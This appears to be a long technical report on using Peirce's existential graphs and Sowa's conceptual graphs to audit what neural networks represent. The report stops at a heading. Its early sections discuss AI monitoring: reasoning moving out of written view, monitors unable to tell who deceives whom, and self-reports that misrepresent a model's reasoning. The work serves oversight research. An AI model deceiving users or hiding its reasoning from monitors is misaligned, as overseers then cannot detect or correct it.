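# Existential graphs and conceptual graphs as an auditable account of what a neural network represents

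## What is being asked, and what an audit needs

A relation graph is a diagram whose nodes stand for things or concepts and whose links stand for relations between them. Family trees and charts of company ownership are examples. Some relation graphs are also logics, with rules that let a person or a computer draw conclusions from the diagram and find contradictions in it. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce devised one such logic, existential graphs, and the computer scientist John Sowa later built another, conceptual graphs, on top of it. An artificial neural network holds what it has learned as many numbers, adjusted by training rather than written by a programmer. The question is whether anyone could write down what a trained network represents as a relation graph and check that graph as an auditor checks a company's books.

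One way to oversee an AI model is to read what it writes, including any reasoning before its answer. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this may work less well as models improve, because more of the work happens inside the network without being written out. The AI company Anthropic, where Lindsey works, found its Claude Mythos 5.2 model much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. When a model doesn't write out its reasoning, overseers have to look for it in the network's internal numbers, which someone has to turn into a form that people can read and dispute.

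### Peirce and Sowa

Peirce (1839–1914) founded American pragmatism and regarded logic as his real vocation, but he earned his living for thirty-two years at the US Coast and Geodetic Survey. He measured gravity there with pendulums, often of his own design. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, his only academic post was teaching logic at Johns Hopkins University from 1879 to 1884. He and the German logician Gottlob Frege, each unaware of the other's work, transformed Aristotelian logic into modern logic.

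According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Deductive Logic* (1995), the problem of relations drove Peirce. Traditional logic could handle properties, such as being a violinist, but had little room for relations, such as loving or giving. In 1883 Peirce presented two formulas that differ only in the order of two subscripts. The one containing *l*ᵢⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ means that everything is at once a lover and a benefactor of something. The one containing *l*ᵢⱼ *b*ⱼᵢ means that everything is a lover of a benefactor of itself. By 1897 he was drawing relations, using an idea from chemistry. Just as an atom has a fixed number of bonds, "loves" has two loose ends and "gives" has three. To draw "John loves Mary", you join each loose end of "loves" to a name.

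The existential graphs grew out of these drawings. Peirce claimed that the graphs' rules of reasoning produce "a moving picture of the action of the mind in thought". Sowa (2013) quotes this line with some sympathy in *From Existential Graphs to Conceptual Graphs*, and it helps explain why someone might try the graphs on a neural network. But Peirce was writing about human thought, and nobody built neural networks to fit his picture.

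Sowa published an article on conceptual graphs in 1976, before he knew of Peirce's diagrams, which he found two years later in Martin Gardner's mathematical games column in *Scientific American*. Sowa (2009) recalls in *Responses to Five Questions on Signs and Meaning* that he noticed the similarity at once, and in his 1984 book he rebuilt the logical foundations of his own notation on Peirce's. The other main ancestor of conceptual graphs is the semantic network, a diagram of linked concepts that researchers in machine translation had used for decades. According to the International Conference on Conceptual Structures' *Conceptual Graphs* page, the aim is a notation that is "logically precise, humanly readable, and computationally tractable", all properties an auditor would want.

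### Who deceives whom

Compare "the model deceives the user" with "the user deceives the model". The words are the same and so are the concepts. As relation graphs, with place 1 for whoever deceives and place 2 for whoever is deceived, they come out differently:

model —1— deceives —2— user

user —1— deceives —2— model

The places are called roles, the things that occupy them are fillers, and the encoding of which filler occupies which role is binding. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same pair of sentences to make a point about safety monitoring. The monitor is there to catch a chatbot that tricks its user. If it detects only which concepts are active, without their bindings, it cannot distinguish this from the everyday nuisance of a user who tries to trick a chatbot.

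A list of concepts leaves out negation as well as roles. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He argues that to understand an AI system we need to know its propositions, which are complete contents that can be true or false, and its attitude to each one, meaning whether it treats the proposition as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

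### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network first replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, which is the same wherever the token appears. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part copies information from one token's position to another's, and the multi-layer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. For example, "Bridge" should get a high probability after "the Golden Gate".

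The layers do not replace one another's work. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token as a residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to. If *e* is the embedding and *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on are the layers' outputs, the stream after layer *n* is simply

*e* + *o*₁ + *o*₂ + … + *o*ₙ.

Layer 30 therefore receives the embedding plus everything the previous 29 layers added. An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes at one layer for one piece of input.

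Attention matters most for the running example, since information about who did what has to travel between words. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and to the stream at position *i* a head adds

Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *W*ₒ*W*ᵥ *x*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is the stream at position *j*, *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and the two *W* matrices, which training has set, pick out what to copy and where in the vector to put it. So where the information comes from is separate from what gets copied. In the usual kind of language model, information moves only forward through the text. At the word "model" in "the model deceives the user", the activations cannot yet reflect the verb. If the network encodes that the model is the deceiver, it must do so at "deceives" or later.

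The quantity of numbers is part of the difficulty. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models Dawlah and colleagues study, has 64 layers and a stream 5,120 numbers wide. If each word of "the model deceives the user" is one token, the stream takes on about 1.6 million values as the model processes the sentence. The relation graph for the same sentence has three labels and two numbered lines.

One also cannot interpret the 1.6 million values one at a time. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the architecture gives no single coordinate a special role. Researchers instead look for features, properties of the input that the network encodes, and usually take them to be directions in the space of activations. The best-known example is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that is most active on texts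 and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, "deceit" is the direction (1, 1) and "user" is the direction (1, −1). The activation (3, 1) then contains two units of deceit and one of user, because 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1). Neither the 3 nor the 1 represents a concept on its own. This is a distributed representation, meaning that each concept is spread over multiple numbers and each number helps represent multiple concepts.

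The same arithmetic shows why binding is a problem. If a network represented a sentence by adding one direction each for "model", "deceives" and "user", then "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model" would have the same sum, because addition ignores order. To distinguish the two sentences, the network must also encode who deceives whom, for example by using separate directions for the model as deceiver and the model as victim. Experiments are needed to determine whether and how real networks do this.

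Most of the experimental work uses two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether the input was a picture of a cat. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Chalmers describes how researchers used both on a network trained to play the board game Othello. A probe could read from the activations whether square e4 held a black tile. When researchers altered the activations to encode a white tile there, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

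The intervention adds evidence that the network uses the information the probe finds. Philosophers who ask what makes an internal state represent something usually appeal to *information* (the state varies with the thing it stands for) or to *use* (the state guides later processing in a way that suits that thing). A successful probe establishes information, but correlations are easy to find, and activations may carry a great deal of information that the network never uses.

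### Four requirements

To be auditable, a graph of a network's representations must have fixed meaning, checkable consequences, faithfulness and coverage. These criteria are this report's own, and no research field or standards body has agreed on them.

*Fixed meaning* requires that each mark stand for one thing wherever it occurs. A direction in the activations that an analyst labels "deceives" might track deceit as a topic, the word "deceives" in a grammar exercise, or the model misleading someone at that moment. Chalmers raises this worry about a feature that researchers labelled "sycophancy". The feature is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy. The graph as a whole needs a fixed reading too. "The model deceives the user" might record what the model takes to be true, what it is aiming at, or the plot of a story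 it is summarising, and only one of these is cause for alarm.

This is a demanding requirement for a system that learned from ordinary language. According to Sowa, Peirce thought that a formal language with exactly one meaning per symbol is good for recording the results of an analysis, but that nobody could learn, discover or persuade with such a language alone. If that is right, there is little reason to expect a network's internal marks to have exactly one meaning each, so the analyst has to show that the labels given to them are accurate.

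*Checkable consequences* means that anyone who applies the rules to the graph gets the same results. For example, "the model deceives the user" implies that something deceives the user. If the auditor adds the statement "nothing deceives the user", a computer can apply the rules and find a contradiction. Without that statement, a graph of a deceitful plan can be consistent, so the auditor has to supply the norm that the plan violates.

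A list of concepts can do well on fixed meaning and still not support conclusions about how the concepts are related. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It returns words with no links between them. If it returned "model", "user" and "deceives", and every word was accurate, there would still be no rule for concluding from those words who is deceiving whom.

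*Faithfulness* requires that changing the part of the network the graph represents changes behaviour as the graph predicts. If the graph contains "the model deceives the user" and the analyst has located the activations that encode it, swapping the model and the user in those activations should make the network behave as though the user were deceiving the model. An equally large change in a random direction should not have this effect.

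An account can meet the criteria for meaning and consequences without being at all faithful. A chatbot asked to diagram its own thinking might produce a neat graph in which the user asks for advice and the model gives it honestly. Every label would be clear and the rules would work, but nothing would connect the graph to the activations. The reasoning that models write out before answering has the same weakness, since, as Chalmers notes, it often misrepresents why the model gave its answer.

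Interventions can also mislead. An edit might change the model's answer about who deceived whom without changing the representation it used to work that out. Dawlah and colleagues call the model's report the readout and the working-out the computation, and they test the two separately. To predict a model's behavior, and not just its reports about itself, an audit needs to examine the computation.

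*Coverage* is the requirement that whatever is missing from the graph is missing from the model. If a graph has coverage, an auditor can infer from the absence of "the model deceives the user" that the model represents no such thing. A graph can lack coverage even when every part of it is faithful. Suppose it contains only "the user asks the model for advice", and every intervention on that relation goes as predicted. The model may still represent the deception elsewhere in its activations, where nobody trained a probe to look. Standard probes find only what their makers chose to look for, and methods that search without a preset list also leave gaps. In the study of Claude 3 Sonnet that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, only a little over half of London's boroughs seemed to have their own features.

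Unlimited coverage is impossible. Chalmers observes that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, which makes the list of beliefs infinite. A graph can omit these extra beliefs because anyone can derive them with its rules of inference. For the rest, it is sensible to ask for coverage within a declared scope, such as every relation of deceiving among the parties to one conversation. Even that goes against the direction of the field. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand networks' mechanisms fully towards safety work that can produce benefits within six to eighteen months. To show that a network contains no representation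 of the model deceiving the user, an auditor would need some of the completeness that both teams have stopped treating as their main goal.

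## Peirce's existential graphs and their rules of proof

Peirce's graphs bear mostly on one of the four requirements for an auditable account, checkable consequences. He invented existential graphs in 1896, about a month after an earlier version called entitative graphs. Writing two statements side by side in an existential graph means that both are true, whereas in an entitative graph it meant that at least one was. He kept working on existential graphs for the rest of his life, and on Christmas Day 1909 he told William James that they "ought to be the logic of the future" (Bellucci and Pietarinen, 2016, *Existential Graphs as an Instrument of Logical Analysis*).

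The system has three parts. Alpha deals with whole statements joined by "and" and "not", and beta adds things and the relations between them. Peirce meant gamma to cover possibility and much else, but never finished it.

### Statements, "and" and "not"

You start with a blank surface called the sheet of assertion. Writing a statement on the sheet asserts it, and writing two statements asserts both. Their position on the sheet doesn't matter, so `a b` and `b a` are the same graph. To deny something, you draw a closed curve, called a cut, around it. Cuts can sit inside one another but can't cross. In typed form, `~( )` stands for a cut, so `~(a)` means that *a* is false.

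This is alpha's whole vocabulary, and it is enough for propositional logic, the logic of whole statements. In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and → means "if … then".

| Graph | Reading | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| `a b` | *a* and *b* | a ∧ b |
| `~(a)` | not *a* | ¬a |
| `~(a b)` | not both *a* and *b* | ¬(a ∧ b) |
| `~(a ~(b))` | if *a*, then *b* | a → b |
| `~(~(a) ~(b))` | *a* or *b*, or both | a ∨ b |
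| blank sheet | always true | ⊤ |
| `~( )` | always false | ⊥ |

The graph for "if *a*, then *b*" rules out only the situation in which *a* is true and *b* is false. Peirce's example was "If it thunders, it lightens", which denies that there is ever thunder without lightning. The last two rows follow from the rest. A blank sheet makes no claim that could be false, and the empty cut denies the blank. Peirce called the empty cut "the blot" in *MS 455-456* (1903), his notes for that year's second Lowell Lecture.

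### Things, relations and scope

Alpha treats "the model deceives the user" as a single letter, so it can't connect that statement with "something deceives the user". Beta can connect them because it has lines of identity. *Existential Graphs*, a tutorial by Peirce with a much later commentary by Sowa, introduces the line with the graph "—man". The heavy line means "there is something", and the whole graph means "there is a man". All the words attached to one line apply to the same thing, so a line with "boy" at one end and "industrious" at the other means that some boy is industrious.

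We type a line by giving it a letter and writing that letter, with a colon, in the outermost area the line reaches. In the formulas, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀x means "for every x".

| Graph | Reading | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| `x: boy(x) industrious(x)` | some boy is industrious | ∃x (boy(x) ∧ industrious(x)) |
| `~(x: phoenix(x))` | there is no phoenix | ¬∃x phoenix(x) |
| `x: ~(phoenix(x))` | something is not a phoenix | ∃x ¬phoenix(x) |
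| `~(x: man(x) ~(dies(x)))` | every man dies | ∀x (man(x) → dies(x)) |
| `x, y: ~(x is y)` | there are at least two things | ∃x ∃y x ≠ y |
| `~(x: ~(y: deceives(x, y)))` | everything deceives something | ∀x ∃y deceives(x, y) |
| `y: ~(x: ~(deceives(x, y)))` | there is something that everything deceives | ∃y ∀x deceives(x, y) |

The two phoenix graphs differ only in whether the line starts inside the cut or outside it. Nesting determines the scope of the quantifiers, as the order of ∃ and ∀ does in a formula. In the last two rows, the first graph means that each thing has a victim, possibly a different one, while the second means that everything has the same victim, because the line for *y* begins outside both cuts.

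Beta has no names. According to Peirce's lecture notes, when you first hear a proper name, all it tells you is that something exists, and only later mentions let you identify the thing with one you have already heard of. "The model deceives the user" therefore has to become

`x, y: model(x) user(y) deceives(x, y)`

which means that some model deceives some user. For *the* model, you would add `~(x, y: model(x) model(y) ~(x is y))`, which denies that there are two. *Relational Diagrams* (2022), which proposes a different notation for database queries, lists the lack of names among beta's limitations. It is an inconvenience more than a gap, since a predicate true of exactly one thing does the same job.

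### Truth from the outside in

Peirce read his graphs from the outermost area inwards, a method he called endoporeutic. Sowa's commentary recasts it as a game between a proposer, who tries to show that the graph is true, and a sceptic, who tries to show that it is false. They judge the graph against a given world, which is a list of things and the relations among them. Roughly, the proposer picks a thing for each line that begins on the sheet, and the sceptic picks one item on the sheet to dispute. If the item is a relation, they look it up in the list. If it is a cut, they swap roles and continue inside it.

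When the graph is `~(x: phoenix(x))`, the sceptic can dispute only the cut, so the players swap roles. The former sceptic now has to produce a phoenix, which is impossible in a world with no phoenixes, so the original proposer wins and the graph is true. Because each round goes deeper into the graph, a finite graph always gives a finite game with a winner.

### The rules and why they are safe

A rule of proof is safe if it can never turn a true graph into a false one, which is how Peirce defined a permissible transformation. You can apply his rules without knowing what any of the words mean, because you only have to count the cuts around the place you want to change and see whether the number is odd or even (zero is even).

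*Erasure* lets you remove anything from an evenly enclosed area. On the sheet, for example, `a b` can become `a`, because if both statements are true, `a` is true.

*Insertion* lets you add anything to an oddly enclosed area. For example, `~(a)` becomes `~(a b)`. If *a* is false, then *a* and *b* can't both be true, whatever *b* is.

The rules for deeper areas follow from what Peirce called the principle of contraposition. Suppose you may change *g* into *h* on the sheet because *h* is true whenever *g* is. Then *g* is false whenever *h* is, so inside a cut you may change *h* into *g*. Each further cut reverses the direction again. You may therefore weaken claims in even areas and strengthen them in odd ones.

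Both rules apply to lines as well as words. You may break a line in an even area and join two lines in an odd one. If you break the line in "some boy is industrious", you get `x, y: boy(x) industrious(y)`, which means that there is a boy and something is industrious, but not necessarily the boy.

*Iteration* lets you copy a graph within its own area or into any area nested inside it, though not into the graph you are copying. The copy must attach to the same lines as the original. *Deiteration* lets you erase anything that could have been such a copy. So `a ~(b)` and `a ~(a b)` are interchangeable. If *a* is true, the inner copy adds nothing. If *a* is false, the whole graph is false whatever is inside the cut. You can't copy a graph outwards, so you can't copy *a* from `~(a)` onto the sheet, which would assert *a* when the graph says it is false.

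The *double cut* rule lets you draw or remove a pair of cuts, one inside the other with nothing between them, around anything in any area. In Sowa's game, the two cuts make the players swap roles twice, which returns them to their original roles. In beta, a line may pass through the gap between the cuts as long as it isn't attached to anything there.

The only axiom is the blank sheet. To prove "if *a*, then *a*", we draw a double cut around nothing, `~( ~( ) )`. We then insert *a* in the odd area to get `~(a ~( ))`, and copy it inwards to get `~(a ~(a))`.

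### Two proofs

Modus ponens is the inference from "*a*" and "if *a*, then *b*" to "*b*". The premises together are

`a ~(a ~(b))`

The *a* inside the cut is a copy of the one on the sheet, so deiteration removes it and leaves `a ~( ~(b) )`. Nothing now lies between the two cuts, and removing them gives `a b`. Erasure then removes *a* and leaves `b`. Peirce analysed the inference into the same three steps in his Lowell notes.

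Suppose instead that someone tries to infer *a* from *b* and "if *a*, then *b*". The premises are `b ~(a ~(b))`. You can deiterate the inner *b* to get `b ~(a ~( ))`, but *a* is still inside a cut, and no rule lets you move it out. Such a rule would be unsound, because both premises are true when *b* is true and *a* is false.

The beta proof starts from two premises, that some model deceives some user and that any model which deceives anything is unsafe. The goal is to show that some model is unsafe.

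| Graph | Move |
|---|---|
| `x, y: model(x) user(y) deceives(x, y) ~(u, v: model(u) deceives(u, v) ~(unsafe(u)))` | write both premises on the sheet |
| `x, y: model(x) user(y) deceives(x, y) ~(model(x) deceives(x, y) ~(unsafe(x)))` | extend lines *x* and *y* into the cut (iteration), then join *u* to *x* and *v* to *y* in this odd area (insertion) |
| `x, y: model(x) user(y) deceives(x, y) ~( ~(unsafe(x)) )` | remove the inner copies of `model(x)` and `deceives(x, y)`, and pull back the loose end of *y* (deiteration) |
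| `x, y: model(x) user(y) deceives(x, y) unsafe(x)` | remove the double cut |
| `x: model(x) unsafe(x)` | erase what you no longer need |

The second row applies the general rule to the particular case by joining their lines. This makes `model(u)` a copy of `model(x)`, which it wasn't before because the two were attached to different lines.

The proof depends on who deceives whom. If the first premise had been that a user deceives a model, the sheet would have `deceives(y, x)` where the rule has `deceives(x, y)`. These aren't copies of each other, so the one inside the rule couldn't be erased. Attaching the rule's lines the other way round wouldn't help, because the rule would then require the user to be a model. In a world with one harmless model and one user who deceives it, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the conclusion can't be proved from these premises.

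### Contradiction, and what follows from it

A set of statements is inconsistent when the rules can turn its graph into the empty cut. The simplest case is `a ~(a)`. Deiterating the inner *a* gives `a ~( )`, and erasing the outer *a* then leaves only `~( )`.

The same method settles the example of the auditor who adds "nothing deceives the user" to the graph of a deceitful model. Written together, the two statements are

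`x, y: model(x) user(y) deceives(x, y) ~(u, v: user(v) deceives(u, v))`

Joining *u* to *x* and *v* to *y* as before makes both items inside the cut copies of items outside it. Deiteration then removes the inner copies, and pulling back the loose ends of the lines leaves the cut empty. *Existential Graphs*, a set of lecture slides by Bram van Heuveln, notes that finding a contradiction often involves only removing things.

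Once you have an empty cut, you can prove anything. Take any graph *g*. The inside of the empty cut is an odd area, so you may insert `~(g)` there, and the result is

`~( ~(g) )`

Removing the double cut leaves *g* on the sheet, and *g* could be any statement, such as "the model is safe" or "the model is unsafe". Conclusions drawn from a graph that contains a contradiction therefore can't be trusted, even when they are unrelated to the contradiction. An auditor should check for an empty cut before trusting any other result, and should keep the derivation of the empty cut because it shows which statements contradict each other.

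### What the rules can prove and what a computer can decide

A set of rules is sound if whatever you derive with them is true in every world where the premises are true. It is complete if you can derive everything that is true in all those worlds. An auditor needs soundness to rely on a proof, and completeness to know that the rules can derive a contradiction if there is one.

The rules are sound because each step preserves truth, as Peirce himself argued. Completeness is harder to prove. Don Roberts in 1963 and Jay Zeman in 1964 gave the modern proofs for alpha and beta, and Sowa's commentary also refers readers to Roberts's 1973 book and Sowa's own 1984 book. One way to prove completeness is to derive the axioms and rules of a system already known to be complete. According to Sowa, you can derive each of Frege's nine axioms from a blank sheet in a few steps, and both of Frege's rules of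 inference, including modus ponens (proved above), from Peirce's rules. Anything provable in Frege's system can therefore be proved with the graphs.

Alpha matches propositional logic, while beta matches first-order logic with equality, the standard logic of things and relations. This difference greatly affects what a computer can do with them. An alpha graph with *n* different letters has only 2ⁿ possible assignments of true and false (1,024 for ten letters), so a computer can try them all and report whether any makes the graph true. Peirce had his own routine for testing whether an alpha graph was possible, and he told his Lowell audience that it required so little intelligence that a machine might perform it.

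No such routine exists for beta. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it is true in all worlds. A computer can still work through the possible derivations one by one. Because the rules are complete, it will eventually reach the empty cut if the premises contradict each other. If they don't, it may run forever, and there is no general way to tell whether a search still in progress will end.

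Searching for a world that makes the premises true doesn't solve this problem, because some graphs are true only in infinite worlds. For example, suppose something exists, everything has something above it, nothing is above itself, and whatever is above a thing is also above everything below that thing. These statements are consistent, since the whole numbers ordered by size satisfy them, but no finite world can.

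The difficulty goes away if the auditor fixes a finite list of things. Three things and a single two-place relation such as "deceives" give nine yes-or-no facts and so 512 possible worlds, which a computer can check instantly. The number of worlds grows quickly with more things and relations, but the search always ends.

### Disagreements about reading the graphs

Suppose a line with no words attached enters a cut on one side and comes out on the other. If a line always stands for one thing, the graph means that something is not itself, which is impossible. Sowa instead reads the cut as denying the connection between the line's two ends. Each end outside the cut is then a separate "there is something", and the graph means that there are at least two things. The typed version `x, y: ~(x is y)` avoids this ambiguity only because whoever typed it has already chosen Sowa's reading.

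*Relational Diagrams* attributes such trouble to the line's two meanings, "there is" and "is the same as", and reports repeated misinterpretations and a continuing debate about how to read valid beta graphs. *On The Reasonable Effectiveness of Relational Diagrams* (2024) makes the same complaint. In *A Tutorial on Visual Representations of Relational Queries*, Gatterbauer (2023) says that beta matches the logic of database queries imperfectly, and blames the mismatch for confusion in later work on the graphs. He helped develop Relational Diagrams, in which a line always joins two attributes and never has a loose end, so he has a rival notation to recommend. But the worry is fair if each mark is meant to have a fixed meaning. The remedy is to state one translation into formulas at the start and use it for every drawing.

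Scholars also disagree about whether Alpha graphs have several readings where formulas have one. You can read `~(a ~(b))` as "if *a*, then *b*", as "not both *a* and not-*b*" or as "either not *a*, or *b*". The philosopher Sun-Joo Shin argued that this sets graphs apart from symbolic notation. Bellucci and Pietarinen reply that her argument assumes the difference it is meant to establish. They find graphs distinctive for their economy, because a single cut both denies its contents and marks how far the denial extends, while a formula needs a negation sign and a pair of brackets. The dispute matters little to an auditor, since the three readings are equivalent in ordinary logic and so have the same consequences.

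The bigger limitation is that nothing in gamma is as settled as alpha and beta. Peirce thought beta much more important than alpha, and gamma incomparably more important than beta. He wanted gamma to handle possibility, properties of properties, and speech that isn't assertion. One of its devices is a cut that means "possibly not" where an ordinary cut means "not". *Two New Gestures on Peirce's Continuum and the Existential Graphs* (2020) praises the graphs as the only system that covers propositional logic, first-order logic and some modal logics (logics of possibility and necessity) with the same rules, by varying only the signs. Still, although beta can state that a model deceives a user, it has no agreed way to mark that as something a model wants, fears or merely supposes.

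### From an instrument of study to a prover

In the Lowell Lectures, Peirce described existential graphs as meant only for the study of logic, and not as a calculus. In the tutorial he said their purpose was to break reasoning into as many distinct steps as possible, so that nobody could overlook one, and he complained that people would think they were meant for reaching conclusions quickly.

Sowa's commentary nevertheless emphasizes how short the proofs are. His main example is Leibniz's theorem that if *p* implies *r* and *q* implies *s*, then *p* and *q* together imply *r* and *s*. Peirce's rules prove it in seven steps from a blank sheet, compared with 43 in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The comparison somewhat overstates the graphs' advantage, because a short proof can still be hard to find. The insertion rule allows *any* graph to be added in an odd area. Someone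 who already knows the proof can insert the right one, but a computer searching blindly has infinitely many to choose from. Peirce knew about this difficulty and distinguished between conclusions that follow from the materials at hand and those that need a new construction, such as extra lines in a geometry proof. He thought mathematics made no real advance without the second kind.

Recent work has tried to make the graphs easier to use as a calculus. *Diagrammatic Algebra of First Order Logic* (Bonchi, Di Giorgio, Haydon and Sobociński, 2024) introduced the calculus of neo-Peircean relations, which uses string diagrams. In these diagrams, boxes represent relations, and the wires connecting them serve as lines of identity. Loose wires at the left and right let you connect one diagram to another. The diagrams switch between white and black where Peirce would draw a cut.

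The two colours correspond to two ways of combining relations, both of which Peirce had used in 1883:

- white: *x* is related to *z* if there is some *y* with R(x, y) **and** S(y, z)
- black: *x* is related to *z* if for every *y*, R(x, y) **or** S(y, z)

If R is "deceives" and S is "employs", the white diagram means that *x* deceives someone who employs *z*, and the black diagram means that *x* deceives everyone who does *not* employ *z*. By themselves, white diagrams can express "and" and "there is", while black diagrams can express "or" and "for every". Together they can express all of first-order logic.

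The main theorem is that a finite set of laws for these diagrams is sound and complete. This gives an unexpected answer to Alfred Tarski's 1941 question of whether a complete set of laws existed for the older calculus of relations, which handles only relations between two things. Later work showed that no finite set is complete for that calculus. The new calculus avoids this limit by being more expressive, and it contains the old one. In *The Calculus of Neo-Peircean Relations*, Bonchi, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2025) add the full proofs and a translation of beta graphs. They also derive iteration and deiteration from their laws, whereas Peirce had to assume them as basic rules.

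They also allow for an empty world, so `~(x: )`, which means that nothing exists, differs from `~( )`, which is a contradiction. Textbook logic usually excludes the empty world and treats the two graphs alike. Nobody has yet built a prover on the calculus, though Bonchi and colleagues list graphical proof assistants as possible future work.

Pablo Donato's *The Flower Calculus* (2024) comes with an early-stage prover. The paper uses intuitionistic logic instead of ordinary logic, so you can't assert "*a* or *b*" without a proof of one of them. This means "if *a*, then *a*" is still a law, but "*a* or not *a*" isn't. In alpha, both are drawn as the same graph, `~(a ~(a))`, so an intuitionistic version needs a way to draw them differently. The mathematician Arnold Oostra had already proposed giving "if … then" its own sign instead of drawing it as a pair of cuts. Donato turns Oostra's nested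 loops inside out, and the result looks like a flower. The centre holds a condition and each petal holds a possible outcome. The flower means that if the centre is true, at least one petal is, so a flower without petals is the negation of its centre.

Donato proves that all his rules are sound and that a subset of them is complete on its own. The rules in this subset never require adding a basic relation that isn't in the statement being proved, so a proof search no longer has to guess what to insert. They are also reversible, so applying one can't turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. He has checked some of the theory in Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Flower Prover, a prototype with a public demonstration, lets users build a proof by manipulating the flowers on screen.

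Another problem for an audit is that graph proofs erase the evidence for their conclusions. The modus ponens proof ends with only `b` on the sheet, and nothing there shows how it was derived. Proof programs such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) keep both a script of the user's steps and a finished proof that a computer can check separately. *Scroll nets* (2025) points out that existential graphs have only the steps, and develops a version that produces both.

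## Sowa's conceptual graphs and automated checking

Unlike Peirce's proofs, which erase their evidence, Sowa's conceptual graphs offer a way of drawing conclusions that keeps it. A computer answers a question by matching a small graph into a larger one, and anyone can check the match node by node. Matching is enough only for graphs that have no "not", so this method covers only part of the logic.

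### Boxes, circles and types

A conceptual graph has boxes for things, which Sowa calls concepts, and circles for the relations between them. In typed form, square brackets replace the boxes and round brackets replace the circles. The running example becomes

`[Deceive]→(Agnt)→[Model]`

`[Deceive]→(Ptnt)→[User]`

where both lines start from the same `[Deceive]` box. "Agnt" is short for agent, the one who acts, and "Ptnt" for patient, the one acted on. Sowa (1992), in *Conceptual Graphs as a Universal Knowledge Representation*, suggests reading an arrow into a circle as "has a" and an arrow out of it as "which is". A deceiving has an agent, which is a model, and it has a patient, which is a user. In first-order logic:

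∃x ∃y ∃z (Deceive(x) ∧ Model(y) ∧ User(z) ∧ Agnt(x, y) ∧ Ptnt(x, z))

Each box stands for a "there is" and each circle for a relation. "Deceives" was a relation with two ends in the beta graphs, but here it is an event with its own box. This makes the graph longer but lets you attach a time, a motive or an adverb to the event. If you don't need those details, you can define a two-place "deceives" as an abbreviation and expand it later.

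A colon inside a box separates the type from the referent, which picks out the individual. `[User: Ana]` is a particular user, while `[User]`, short for `[User: *]`, is some user or other. Names are a convenient addition, since Beta had none. Sowa also uses `#` for "the", as in `[Model: #]`. In his 2008 handbook chapter on conceptual graphs, he treats this sign as the mark of an unfinished reading. The graph is neither true nor false until someone replaces the sign with a name or a link to another box. An auditor should therefore name the model under audit, as in `[Model: M1]`.

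Before drawing a graph, you set up a vocabulary that arranges the types in a hierarchy. The examples below need only three entries: Deceive ≤ Mislead, Model ≤ System and User ≤ Person, where ≤ means "is a special case of". Each entry stands for a general statement, such as ∀x (Deceive(x) → Mislead(x)). Relations can have a hierarchy too, and a type can be a special case of several others. *Visual reasoning with graph-based mechanisms* (Chein, Mugnier and Croitoru, 2013) gives a sample vocabulary in which Woman is a special case of both Female and Adult.

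Conceptual-graph vocabularies can be very large in practice. *Extensions of Simple Conceptual Graphs* (Baget and Mugnier, 2011) describes a document-retrieval experiment that took about 400,000 types from a thesaurus used in French libraries. Humanities students drew the graphs. They had never heard of conceptual graphs but learned quickly, and a senior librarian thought highly of their indexing.

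### What came from Peirce and what Sowa added

Sowa first used the boxes and circles in 1968, in a term paper for Marvin Minsky's AI course at MIT. The 1976 article presented the graphs as an intermediate step between English questions and a relational database. The main idea the 1984 book took from Peirce was the cut. Sowa drew it as a rectangle, partly because rectangles nest better than ovals, and marked negation with ~. A rectangle without that mark is an ordinary concept box that contains a graph, so you can give it a type and connect relations to it.

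Sowa's graphs use a box to mean "there is", where Peirce's use a line. The arrows in Sowa's graphs only connect relations to the things they relate. Sowa added types, names, signs for "every" and for plurals, and nodes that compute functions. He took roles such as agent and patient from linguistics.

The ISO standard for Common Logic (ISO/IEC 24707) connects the two notations precisely. It defines a family of logical languages with a shared meaning, including a core and an extended form of conceptual graphs. The core has only "and", "not" and "there is", like Peirce's graphs. The extended form adds types, "every" and boxes for "if" and "then", and the standard defines it by translation into the core. In the core, the running example is

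`[*x] [*y] [*z] (Deceive ?x) (Model ?y) (User ?z) (Agnt ?x ?y) (Ptnt ?x ?z)`

where `*x` introduces a thing and `?x` refers back to it. The types have become one-place relations, and what remains is a beta graph with three lines of identity. Peirce's rules therefore apply to it. John Stewart built a theorem prover on those rules for a 1996 master's thesis, and according to Sowa's chapter it performed about as well as provers that use resolution, a standard method.

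Common Logic does not treat type mismatches as errors. It accepts `[Elephant: 23]` as a valid but false statement, whereas a strictly typed language would report an error. If a tool that decodes a network puts the wrong thing in a box, an auditor may get a false statement without a warning.

### Answering a question by projection

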